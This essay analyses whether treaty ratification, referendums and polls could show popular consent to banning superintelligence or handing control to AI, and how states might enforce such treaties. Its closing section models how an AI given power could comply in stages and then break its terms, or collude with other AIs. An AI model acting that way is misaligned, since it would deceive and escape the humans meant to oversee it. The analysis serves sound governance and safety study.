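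About 6 billion people, or 74 per cent of the world, live in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005. India accounts for much of the change. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion are among those who lost them. The Indian government rejects V-Dem's classification of the country as an autocracy, and some other indices still count it as a flawed democracy. Counting India as a democracy would reduce the autocratic share to about 56 per cent.

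Other countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy. Nord and colleagues estimate that there are 87 democracies, with a plausible range of 74 to 95. Their uncertain cases include Indonesia and Mexico, which they class as autocracies. If India and all the borderline autocracies were counted as democracies, autocracies would still govern about half of humanity.

The country totals do not match the list of states that could ratify a treaty. V-Dem rates Taiwan, Kosovo, Hong Kong, Somaliland and Zanzibar separately and divides Palestine in two. It also leaves out 24 small states, none with more than half a million people. These differences barely affect the population shares.

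Autocrats sometimes adopt popular policies, and many of their citizens presumably support the Montreal Protocol, so the figures do not mean that three-quarters of humanity would oppose a treaty their governments ratified. But where voters cannot remove a government and newspapers cannot criticise it, nothing reliably keeps its treaty policy in line with public opinion, and outsiders have trouble finding out what that opinion is.

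### One Indian ratification and one Tuvaluan ratification

The 2024 edition of the UN's population projections puts India at about 1.464 billion people in mid-2025 and Tuvalu at about 9,500. India's ratification therefore represents about 154,000 times as many people as Tuvalu's.

By the same projections, the 98 least populous of the 197 states have about 260 million people between them, which is roughly 3 per cent of humanity and fewer people than live in Indonesia. The seven most populous states (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) contain just over half of the world's people, so a treaty ratified by the other 190 would still lack the governments of most of humanity.

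Once all 197 states have ratified, every government has agreed, whatever its size. But as evidence of what people want, the ratifications depend heavily on a few populous states. India and China govern about 35 per cent of humanity. If either government misjudged its public, accurate ratifications from a hundred small democracies could not make up for it.

Nord and colleagues prefer population-weighted averages for much the same reason, since they do not think progress in the Seychelles compensates for decline in India. The average level of democracy across countries has fallen back to where it was in 1995, while the population-weighted average has fallen back to where it was in 1978.

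### Executive acts, parliamentary votes and referendums

A government may ratify a treaty on its own authority, after a vote in parliament, or after a referendum. Parliaments have gained a larger role in treaty-making over the past two centuries, according to Verdier and Versteeg's *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal*, which covers 101 countries from 1815 to 2013. Many countries still let the executive make some binding agreements without parliament's approval, though usually within significant limits.

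Whether a country requires parliament to approve treaties is almost unrelated to whether it is democratic. Verdier and Versteeg (2015), in *International Law in National Legal Systems*, found a correlation of 0.06 between the two across their sample, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Autocracies commonly require legislative approval, just as they commonly hold elections. In China, for example, the standing committee of the national legislature decides on ratification, but no opposition party can win seats in that legislature. If 150 states reported that their parliaments had approved a handover to AI, we would need to know which parliaments could have refused before giving that number much weight.

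Few countries require a legislative supermajority to ratify a treaty, and having this rule is not a reliable sign of democracy. Opinio Juris' *Comparativism and Constitutional Structure* (2008) reports that the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, in a 2008 survey of national rules, found only five besides the United States: Algeria, Burundi, Iraq, the Philippines and Poland. V-Dem now classes the first four as autocracies. Only 23 countries, including the United States, had voting rules for treaties that differed from their rules for ordinary laws. Elsewhere, a handover to AI might need no larger majority than an ordinary law, unless the constitution has special provisions for giving up sovereignty.

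The American rule is also less strict in practice than it looks. *Treaties' End* (Hathaway, 2008) counted fewer than 400 agreements between 1980 and 2000 that went to the Senate as treaties, and another 2,744 executive agreements that the president did not obviously make on sole authority. Many of these executive agreements relied on powers that Congress had already granted by statute. The choice of route often follows habit. Extradition and human rights agreements always went to the Senate as treaties, and arms control agreements almost always did, while investment agreements used both routes. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 also requires Congress or the Senate to approve any agreement that would limit American armed forces. No such habit exists for a handover to AI, so a president could try to choose the easier route.

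In Britain a treaty can be ratified without any vote in Parliament. If the House of Commons objects within 21 sitting days, the government may give its reasons for ratifying and start another 21-day period, in which the Commons can object again. The House of Lords can only delay ratification. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, count Britain among the countries with binding parliamentary approval but call it a borderline case, because Parliament does not have to vote in favour. Even a vote in favour would be an imperfect guide to British opinion, since Labour won 63 per cent of the seats at the 2024 election with 34 per cent of the votes.

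Few populations chose the rules by which their state ratifies treaties. Cope and colleagues traced these rules in 108 countries over nearly two hundred years and found that most descend from a few Western European models, which spread through colonial rule and usually survived independence. A country may therefore commit to handing the future to AI through a procedure that a colonial power designed for treaties on matters such as fishing rights and postal service.

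Referendums on treaties are much less common, and constitutions that require them generally do so only for particular subjects. Switzerland must hold one before it joins a collective security organisation or a supranational community, and a majority of both voters and cantons must approve. The *Urgent Joint Opinion on the Draft Law 3612* explains that in Ukraine, a law ratifying a treaty that changes the national territory must go to a referendum. Under the draft law, the result is binding only if half of the electorate takes part. These rules reflect a view that some losses are too serious for a parliament to accept alone. A country that requires a popular vote before ceding territory has good reason to require one before ceding control of the future to AI.

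### Denmark in 1992 and Ireland in 2008

Referendums also allow a direct test, because they show what voters think of a treaty that their representatives have already accepted.

Denmark's constitution lets parliament transfer powers to an international body if five-sixths of its members agree. Otherwise the government must hold a referendum. In May 1992 parliament approved the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, by 130 votes to 25. That was 84 per cent of the votes cast, but 20 votes short of the 150 needed. On 2 June voters rejected the treaty by 50.7 per cent to 49.3 per cent, a margin of about 47,000 votes, on a turnout of 83 per cent.

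The other governments did not want to renegotiate the treaty, so at a summit in Edinburgh that December they left its text unchanged and agreed on exemptions for Denmark from the single currency, common defence, EU citizenship and some cooperation on justice and policing. The Socialist People's Party, which had campaigned against the treaty, now supported it. In May 1993 Danes approved the treaty with the exemptions by 56.7 to 43.3 per cent.

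Ireland votes on major EU treaties because its Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the government could not ratify one without amending the constitution, which requires a referendum. It was the only member state to hold a popular vote on the Lisbon Treaty. The three largest parties, which held about nine-tenths of the seats in the lower house, all supported the treaty, but in June 2008 voters rejected it by 53.4 per cent to 46.6 per cent. In a survey for the European Commission afterwards, 22 per cent of no voters said they had voted that way because they did not know enough about the treaty, which was the most common reason given.

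Irish voters accepted the same text in October 2009, by 67.1 per cent to 32.9 per cent. By then the other governments had guaranteed that the treaty would not affect Irish tax rates, military neutrality or abortion law, and had promised that every country would keep its own European commissioner. Ireland had also fallen into a banking crisis, and unemployment had roughly doubled, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in the vote came from the guarantees and how much from fear about the economy.

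In February 2005 the two houses of France's parliament, meeting together, voted by 730 to 66 for the constitutional change needed to ratify a proposed treaty establishing a European constitution. Three months later, 54.7 per cent of voters rejected the treaty in a referendum. Governments put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which France ratified through parliament in 2008 without another referendum.

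Even when most voters agree with parliament, their majority may be much smaller. Luxembourg's parliament gave the European constitution its first approval without any votes against, but only 56.5 per cent of voters supported it in July 2005. A parliament's vote may be a fair guide to what most people want but a very poor guide to how many disagree.

These cases cannot show how often governments and voters disagree. All four countries are rich European democracies, and the treaties all concerned the same institution. Where a referendum is optional, a government that expects to lose may avoid holding one, which would make disagreement look rarer than it is. But governments and constitutions also reserve referendums for the most contentious treaties, which would make disagreement look more common. People also remember rejections better than approvals such as Ireland's, where about 69 per cent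 of voters backed Maastricht two weeks after the Danes rejected it. And some voters use a referendum to punish an unpopular government, so even a clear no may not be a judgment on the treaty.

Before the second votes in Denmark and Ireland, governments found out what voters disliked and changed some of it, which is roughly how consent ought to work. But they repeated only the votes they had lost. If an unpopular treaty had a 30 per cent chance of passing each of five independent votes, it would have an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once. Denmark and Ireland could still reconsider later, as Britain did in 2016 when it voted to leave the EU. Voters could not reconsider a permanent handover to AI, so letting governments repeat the vote until they won would be much more dangerous.

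Turnout matters as well. The winning side in Ireland's second vote made up about two-fifths of registered voters, and in Denmark's just under half.

### What ratification signifies when it costs little

A government reveals more about its intentions by accepting a burdensome obligation than by accepting one it can ignore. Spilker and Koubi studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000 and found that states were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, those with precise obligations, strong monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement procedures. Near-universal ratification is therefore easiest to get for treaties that require the least of states.

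Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) tested what ratification means where enforcement is weak. Her data covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics in 166 countries over nearly forty years. For torture, she graded each country on a five-point scale using the US State Department's annual human rights reports. She compared countries that had ratified the relevant treaties with those that had not, using statistical models to control for factors such as wealth, war and type of government.

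Countries that had ratified often had records no better than those that had not, and in several comparisons their records were worse than the models predicted. The main exception was full democracies, where ratification was associated with better practices. Hathaway suggested that a treaty both creates obligations and lets a government express a position. When nobody monitors the obligations closely, a government can win praise for the position and may face less pressure to change its practices.

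Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks objected in 2003 that her data might measure reporting rather than abuse. Ratification can make it easier for victims and campaigners to document violations, so a country's record may look worse while its conduct improves. They also doubted that a treaty's influence begins at ratification. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss strengthened the first objection by arguing that monitors had applied stricter standards over time. After he adjusted for this, ratifying the UN Convention against Torture was associated with better treatment of people. The claim that treaties make matters worse therefore looks doubtful. But many governments that torture have ratified a treaty against it, so ratification alone is weak evidence of what a state will do, and even weaker evidence of what its people want.

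The Convention on the Rights of the Child became nearly universal in part because states could qualify their consent. It has 196 parties, and the United States is the only UN member that has not ratified it. The Convention forbids reservations (formal statements that exclude or modify a duty for the state making them) that are incompatible with its object and purpose. Even so, Saudi Arabia entered a reservation to every article that conflicts with Islamic law, and Iran reserved the right not to apply anything incompatible with Islamic law or its existing legislation. Singapore declared that the Convention did not prohibit the judicious use of corporal punishment. Several European governments objected that sweeping reservations left it unclear what those states had agreed to, but generally still treated them as parties.

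The United States signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995, but no president has sent it to the Senate, where opponents fear that it would weaken parents' rights. It is not obvious that every country that has ratified protects children better than the United States does. The United States has not ratified mostly because its domestic procedure is demanding and the opposition is organised. Both obstacles make an American ratification more informative when it does happen.

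An authorising treaty could prohibit reservations, as the Montreal Protocol does, but it would be harder to make governments take the decision seriously. A treaty that permitted a handover at some future date, once experts had certified an AI as safe, might have no consequences for a government on the day it ratified. Officials might sign to please an ally or obtain aid, expecting the handover never to happen. A government can sign a human rights treaty as a gesture and then carry on as before, but after a handover, an AI could carry out the treaty whether or not the governments had meant it.

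### What polls have asked about superintelligence

Polls can reach people whom governments do not consult, but polls on superintelligence have covered few of the world's people, and most were about a decision other than whether to hand the future to AI.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, shortly before it launched its call for a ban. Sixty-four per cent agreed that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would support lifting a ban after enough testing with people who would want it kept forever.

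In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in Britain for ControlAI, a campaign group. Sixty per cent supported a law against developing AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Both polls have a sampling error of about two percentage points. More uncertainty comes from the wording of the questions, which campaigners for restrictions commissioned, and from how little most respondents had probably thought about the subject.

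Finke considers public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain, which together have about 5 per cent of the world's people, but notes that data from most countries are sparse. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, not including China, but it asked about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The figure was about 50 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in South Korea, so American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

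Neither the American nor the British question asked whether AI should take over from humans. A 2021 survey by Spain's IE University came closer, asking 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm that had access to their data. Support was 51 per cent among the Europeans overall, 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of British respondents and 60 per cent of Americans were against.

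The question concerned only some seats in a parliament, which people could presumably take back, and respondents may have been expressing contempt for politicians more than confidence in AI. AI has also changed a great deal since 2021. Still, the result should worry anyone who assumes that the public everywhere would reject a handover, or who would treat a favourable poll as consent to one.

A much better survey is feasible. The UN Development Programme's Peoples' Climate Vote of 2024 covered more than 73,000 people in 77 countries with 87 per cent of the world's population. Interviewing 1,000 people in each of 197 states would take 197,000 interviews and, if people answered freely, would measure opinion in most states to within about three percentage points.

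In many countries, people might not tell pollsters what they really think. Researchers can partly get around this with a list experiment. They give one random group a list of three statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive fourth statement. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.9, about half of the second group agrees with the sensitive statement, yet no individual has revealed a view on it. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, somewhat below the figure from direct questions. The method protects people who would otherwise hide their opinions, but it doesn't show what they would have thought if they had heard both sides.

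### What a ratification record would need to contain

The UN's treaty records list the date on which each state ratified and any reservations it made. For a handover to AI, evidence of popular consent would require a good deal more:

- **The domestic decision.** Each state would publish who approved the treaty, by what vote, and whether those who voted against could do so safely.
- **A direct vote on the treaty itself.** The question would state plainly that the handover is permanent, and opponents would have money, airtime and freedom to campaign. Independent observers would report on whether they did.
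- **Every vote held, including those the government lost.** The rules would fix in advance how soon a government may ask again and what must have changed.
- **Support as a share of all adults.** A result of 60 per cent on a 50 per cent turnout is the active agreement of 30 per cent of the electorate.
- **Independent surveys before and after the vote.** These would test whether people understood what they were agreeing to and whether their support lasted. In countries without free speech, they would have to use methods that conceal individual answers.
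- **Payments and threats.** The record would disclose what other states had offered for the ratification or threatened if it did not come.

It would also need a worldwide count of votes. If the treaty passed in all 197 countries with 51 per cent of the vote in each, ratification would look unanimous even though 49 per cent of voters had opposed it. How much opposition to a handover is acceptable is a moral question, but people would need the worldwide count to discuss it.

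## What could be done about states that refuse or defect

A government can stay out of a treaty, or ratify it and later leave or break it. The other states then have to decide how they may respond. A decision about AI could face two opposite kinds of defector. An early builder develops superintelligence, or puts AI systems in charge, before anyone has authorised it, while a refusing state rejects a handover that other states have authorised.

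Enforcing a ban against a state that builds early means making it stop, by cutting off its supply of chips or, at worst, destroying a data centre. Its people would keep the same government. Enforcing a handover against a state that refuses would mean replacing its government with an AI and suppressing anyone who resisted.

If the handover needed every state's ratification, any state could block it by refusing. Coercion therefore becomes an issue only if the treaty lets the handover begin without some states, or if a state ratifies and later changes its mind.

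### Outsiders, withdrawal and breach in treaty law

Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it unless that state agrees. Article 34 therefore protects a state that refuses a handover, which would keep its legal independence even if the other 196 states ratified one. It equally protects a state that builds superintelligence early, because a ban agreed by the other 196 would not oblige that state to stop.

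The UN Security Council is the main way to bind states that refuse to ratify a treaty, because every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. In 2004 the Council required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and no state had to ratify a treaty. It could ban superintelligence in the same way. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so it could not act against the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI. It probably could not order states to hand the future to AI, since the Charter requires it to respect the UN's purposes, which include self-determination.

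A state that lawfully leaves a treaty is normally free of it from then on. Article 70 makes an exception if the treaty provides otherwise, so drafters can make some duties outlast membership. A party may also try to leave because circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks a likely case under a cap on AI training would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But the parties would struggle to call that unforeseen, because people drafting such treaties already discuss it.

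Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties can then agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty, any other party can suspend its own obligations without the rest agreeing.

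This remedy works badly for AI. If one party to a ban secretly trained a forbidden system, Article 60 could free the others to do the same. That threat might deter cheating, but carrying it out would restart the race that the ban was meant to prevent. Under a treaty authorising a handover, suspension would come too late, because the parties would already have given up control. The Convention lets a treaty set its own remedies for a breach, and an AI treaty would need them.

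### How a treaty can stop being universal

The Montreal Protocol stopped being universal for about half a year when South Sudan became independent in July 2011. A 1978 convention sets rules for which treaties a new state inherits, but only about two dozen states have joined it, and practice varies.

A new state can also inherit dangerous technology. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory and were not parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. All three joined, but Ukraine did so only in December 1994, after negotiating compensation and security assurances. Russia, which gave one of those assurances, invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. If a country with large data centres broke up, Ukraine's experience might make its successors reluctant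 to give up their chips when other governments asked.

A new government inherits its predecessor's treaties but may want to leave them. If a treaty made universal ratification a condition for a handover, the condition would no longer hold if a state withdrew, or a new state formed, between the last ratification and the handover. The treaty would therefore need a rule about when the condition must be met.

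### North Korea's departure from the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In early 1993 international inspectors suspected that it had made more plutonium than it had declared and demanded access to two sites. North Korea responded by announcing that it would withdraw. The treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, then revived it in January 2003 and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

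According to Finke, the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate, but this has made little practical difference. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and within a week the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that it end its programme and return to the treaty. The resolution also banned trade in major weapons and luxury goods and froze assets linked to the programme. North Korea has since carried out five more tests, and the Council has added much harsher sanctions, including a ban on its coal exports.

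Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, though they acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The precedent is narrower than they suggest. The Security Council's authority came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had accepted when it joined the UN in 1991, and the resolution did not authorise force. It is therefore a precedent for Council sanctions on a former party, but not for attacks by individual states.

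A state can make enforcement too dangerous even without nuclear weapons. In 1994, before North Korea had a bomb, the United States considered striking its main reactor, but a strike risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

### The United States and the climate treaties

The United States has twice left the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It joined in 2016, left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). It is also leaving the parent treaty, the UN climate convention, but was still a party in November 2026 because that exit does not take effect until 2027, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports.

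Unlike North Korea, the United States faced no dispute about whether it had left lawfully, because the Paris Agreement lets a party leave with a year's notice and sets no penalty. The changes also followed elections, so four decisions by three presidents each counted in turn as the will of the same state. This is a problem for treating ratification as lasting consent, especially if the next president could not reverse the decision.

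André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 UN climate conference, said in November 2026 that no other country had followed the United States out of either treaty. But one large country's departure can do damage. A UN report attributed its worse forecast than the year before to the US withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions. It now projects about 2.6°C of warming by 2100 even if governments keep their promises, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

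Climate cooperation can survive a state's departure because other states' emissions cuts still help. A ban on superintelligence probably could not survive losing a leading AI power, because one state building it would be enough to defeat the ban.

### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California wrote their draft with this problem in mind. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ computational operations, a limit that several models had already passed by 2025. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) in monitored facilities. States that did not join would get no access to such chips.

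Scher and colleagues want the limits to apply to countries outside the agreement because they think a pause by fewer countries would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else through security guarantees, access to permitted AI and, if necessary, sanctions.

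The response to a suspected violation would escalate:

1. A party asks the suspected state for an explanation, which is due within five days.
2. If the agreement's executive council finds that a party has broken the rules, it can order closer monitoring, make the party give up hardware, or call for sanctions.
3. States may restrict trade, assets and visas, or appeal to the Security Council. They can direct these measures at outsiders as well as parties.
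4. As a last resort, a state may take "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and states may not use them to take territory or bring about regime change. The acting state must explain itself publicly and stop once the threat is gone. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

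Article XV lets a state withdraw with a year's notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, it must help the others ensure it cannot build dangerous AI, by surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues think leaving has to be difficult because if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. They also considered stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

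The draft makes the threat of force explicit for two reasons. A government that knows what will follow is less likely to miscalculate, and written rules can restrain states that might use force anyway. Both are sensible, but critics can object that the draft abandons consent, since a state that refuses to join has no lawful way to avoid the rules.

The objection is weaker for a state that joined and then left. By ratifying, it accepted Article XV's terms for withdrawal. But the right to withdraw then has little value, because the state loses its seat and its chips and can still be attacked. A state that never joined has agreed to none of this. The parties can promise one another not to object to a strike on that state, but under Article 34 they cannot give up its rights.

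The draft also gives much power to whoever judges the evidence. Any party may act on what it considers "credible evidence", and the council that reviews the action would initially consist of the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar proposal on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members elected by the parties. This would make it harder for two governments to cover for each other, but the council would still rule on states outside the treaty, which had no vote in choosing it.

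Cyprus shows how a treaty's limits on force can fail. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey signed a treaty guaranteeing the island's independence. If joint action proved impossible, each could act alone, but only to restore the constitutional order. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and its troops are still there. A promise not to use Protective Actions for territorial gain would need someone able to make the acting state leave.

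### Whether enforcement counts as self-defence

Supporters of the draft can reply that nobody needs an attacker's consent to stop an attack. If a man in a block of flats is building a bomb, his neighbours may take it from him even if he never agreed to a rule against them. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, and cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

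*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, adds that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race, because racing would lead to its own death. If a leader did not understand, the page argues, a coalition of major powers could make clear that it would treat any attempt as a threat to its members' lives. As support, the page cites North Korea, which defied the law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them.

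The North Korean comparison supports the opposite conclusion. North Korea built nuclear weapons because its leaders thought having them would keep the regime safe, and it could then refrain from using them. With superintelligence, building the system may itself be fatal. A leader who expected it to protect his country might build it anyway, for the same reason.

The legal argument for attacking a state in self-defence because it is training an AI system is doubtful. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor before it began operating, and claimed to be defending itself against a future nuclear weapon. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the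 Charter.

The moral argument is stronger, but it depends heavily on how likely the disaster is. With eight billion people alive, a project with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of 800 million deaths, and a careful strike on an empty data centre would be easy to defend. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, and the strike could easily start a war that killed more. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least this much, and the coalition that carried out the strike would be acting on its own estimate.

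Force can also make a danger harder to see. The website cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence that enforcement has worked before. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. A state whose data centres had been bombed might build the next ones underground.

Cutting off supplies is a better first response because it usually kills nobody and needs little cooperation from the target. Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. He recommends export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside a ban who tries to build superintelligence. He also warns that better algorithms and smaller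 chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

Self-defence can probably justify coercing a state that tries to build superintelligence early, if the evidence of danger is good and peaceful measures have failed. But in practice, states could use force only against weaker countries. Nobody could safely bomb data centres in the United States, China or Russia, so the countries best able to build superintelligence would have to restrain themselves.

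### Whether self-defence could justify enforcing a handover

A country that refuses a handover and continues to govern itself is not attacking anyone. If others feared that it would later build a rival AI or start a nuclear war, they could ask for controls on its chips or weapons and leave its government in place. The new order would be incomplete without that country, as supporters of the handover might point out, but this would be inconvenient rather than dangerous.

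The argument from self-defence would help the refusing state more than the states trying to coerce it. If a country may destroy a foreign data centre because the AI inside might kill or subjugate its people, a refusing state could claim the same right against the data centres that would run the handover. The other states could reply that they had tested the AI and all ratified the treaty, but the refusing state never agreed to rely on their tests. Starting the handover without universal consent could therefore give nuclear-armed holdouts a reason to attack.

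A state that ratified a handover and then changed its mind before the handover began would be breaking a promise, so the other states would have a stronger complaint against it than against one that never ratified. But courts in many countries will not force a person to keep a promise to work for someone or to marry, because some promises are too personal to enforce directly. The courts may award compensation instead. A people's promise to give up governing itself seems at least as personal.

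The American Civil War is an awkward precedent because the federal government used force to bring back eleven southern states that had tried to leave a union they or their predecessors had joined by consent. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the Supreme Court held that Texas had joined a perpetual union, which it could leave only through revolution or with the other states' consent. Someone could argue ratifying a handover would be just as final. But the best justification for the war was that it ended slavery, which had denied millions of southerners any say in union or secession. White southerners also regained their votes and seats in Congress after the war, whereas a people forced into a permanent handover would have no share in the new government.

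### What states have agreed by November 2026

No treaty bans superintelligence or authorises handing the future to AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable AI systems may become. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but set up no way to check this.

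In September 2026 the United States and China announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements were almost identical but gave the talks different names. The White House called the talks a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China called them a dialogue on AI. The American name therefore does not mean that the two governments have agreed on anything about AI that surpasses humans.

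Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that the lack of global governance posed an enormous risk.

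Trump and Xi Jinping met after the speech. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries both accounts. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough at the summit, which came days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology.

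The closest the two governments have come to an agreement is a political statement that humans should stay in command, which is the opposite of a handover. The statement concerns military use and provides for no inspections or penalties. Of the six stages in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the talks and the incident channel belong to the first two, and binding limits on training would come only in the third. The enforcement problem for now is therefore that no treaty prohibits a state from building early.

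### Enforcing the terms after a handover

A handover treaty would presumably include terms for humanity's benefit, such as guaranteed incomes, protected territory or freedom of religion. Only states would be parties to the treaty, so the AI would not be bound by it unless someone had made a separate agreement with it or trained it to respect the terms. If the AI broke the terms, states could protest and declare the treaty at an end, but the AI would still be in power. Miotti warns that superintelligent systems could overpower any country's security forces.

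An AI that cared only about its own aims would have reason to comply with a term if *pL* > *G*, where *G* is what it would gain by breaking the term, *p* is the chance that humans would notice, and *L* is the loss they could then impose on it. If *G* is 10, *p* is 0.5 and *L* is 100, the expected loss is 50, so the AI has reason to comply. After a permanent handover, *L* falls to roughly zero, so the AI would gain by breaking the term even if monitoring made humans certain to notice.

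Transferring power in stages would give states only limited protection. If they handed over ten powers one at a time, they could stop the process whenever the AI broke a term. But an AI that planned to break the terms could comply until it had the tenth. Nine successful stages would be good evidence that the AI was competent, but much weaker evidence that it would keep its promises once nobody could stop it.

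States could instead keep a way to punish the AI. The switches and renewable chip licences that Scher and colleagues suggest for use between countries might also let human governments disable an AI that broke its terms. But as long as these devices worked, states could take back the AI's power, so they would only have delegated it, not handed it over. Several AI systems could also share power, with each able to punish the others. This might restrain a single bad system, but people would still depend on the rest to act on their behalf and not to make a deal among themselves.

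Hong Kong is a partial precedent for a transfer of power with conditions attached. In a 1984 treaty, Britain agreed to return Hong Kong to China in 1997, and China promised to leave the territory's way of life unchanged for 50 years. Hong Kong's people had no vote on the treaty. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the treaty no longer had any practical significance, and in 2020 China imposed a security law under which the authorities have jailed many opposition politicians. Britain declared China in breach of the treaty, which China denies, but could not make China change its policy. Britain could offer many Hong Kong residents a new home, but after a worldwide handover to AI, there might be no country outside the AI's control to take people in.

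The AI, by contrast, could easily enforce the treaty against people. If a government later tried to take back its army or build a rival system, the AI could stop it and cite that country's ratification as authority. Any check on whether the AI would keep its side of the treaty would have to happen before the transfer, while a state that doubted the results could still refuse.
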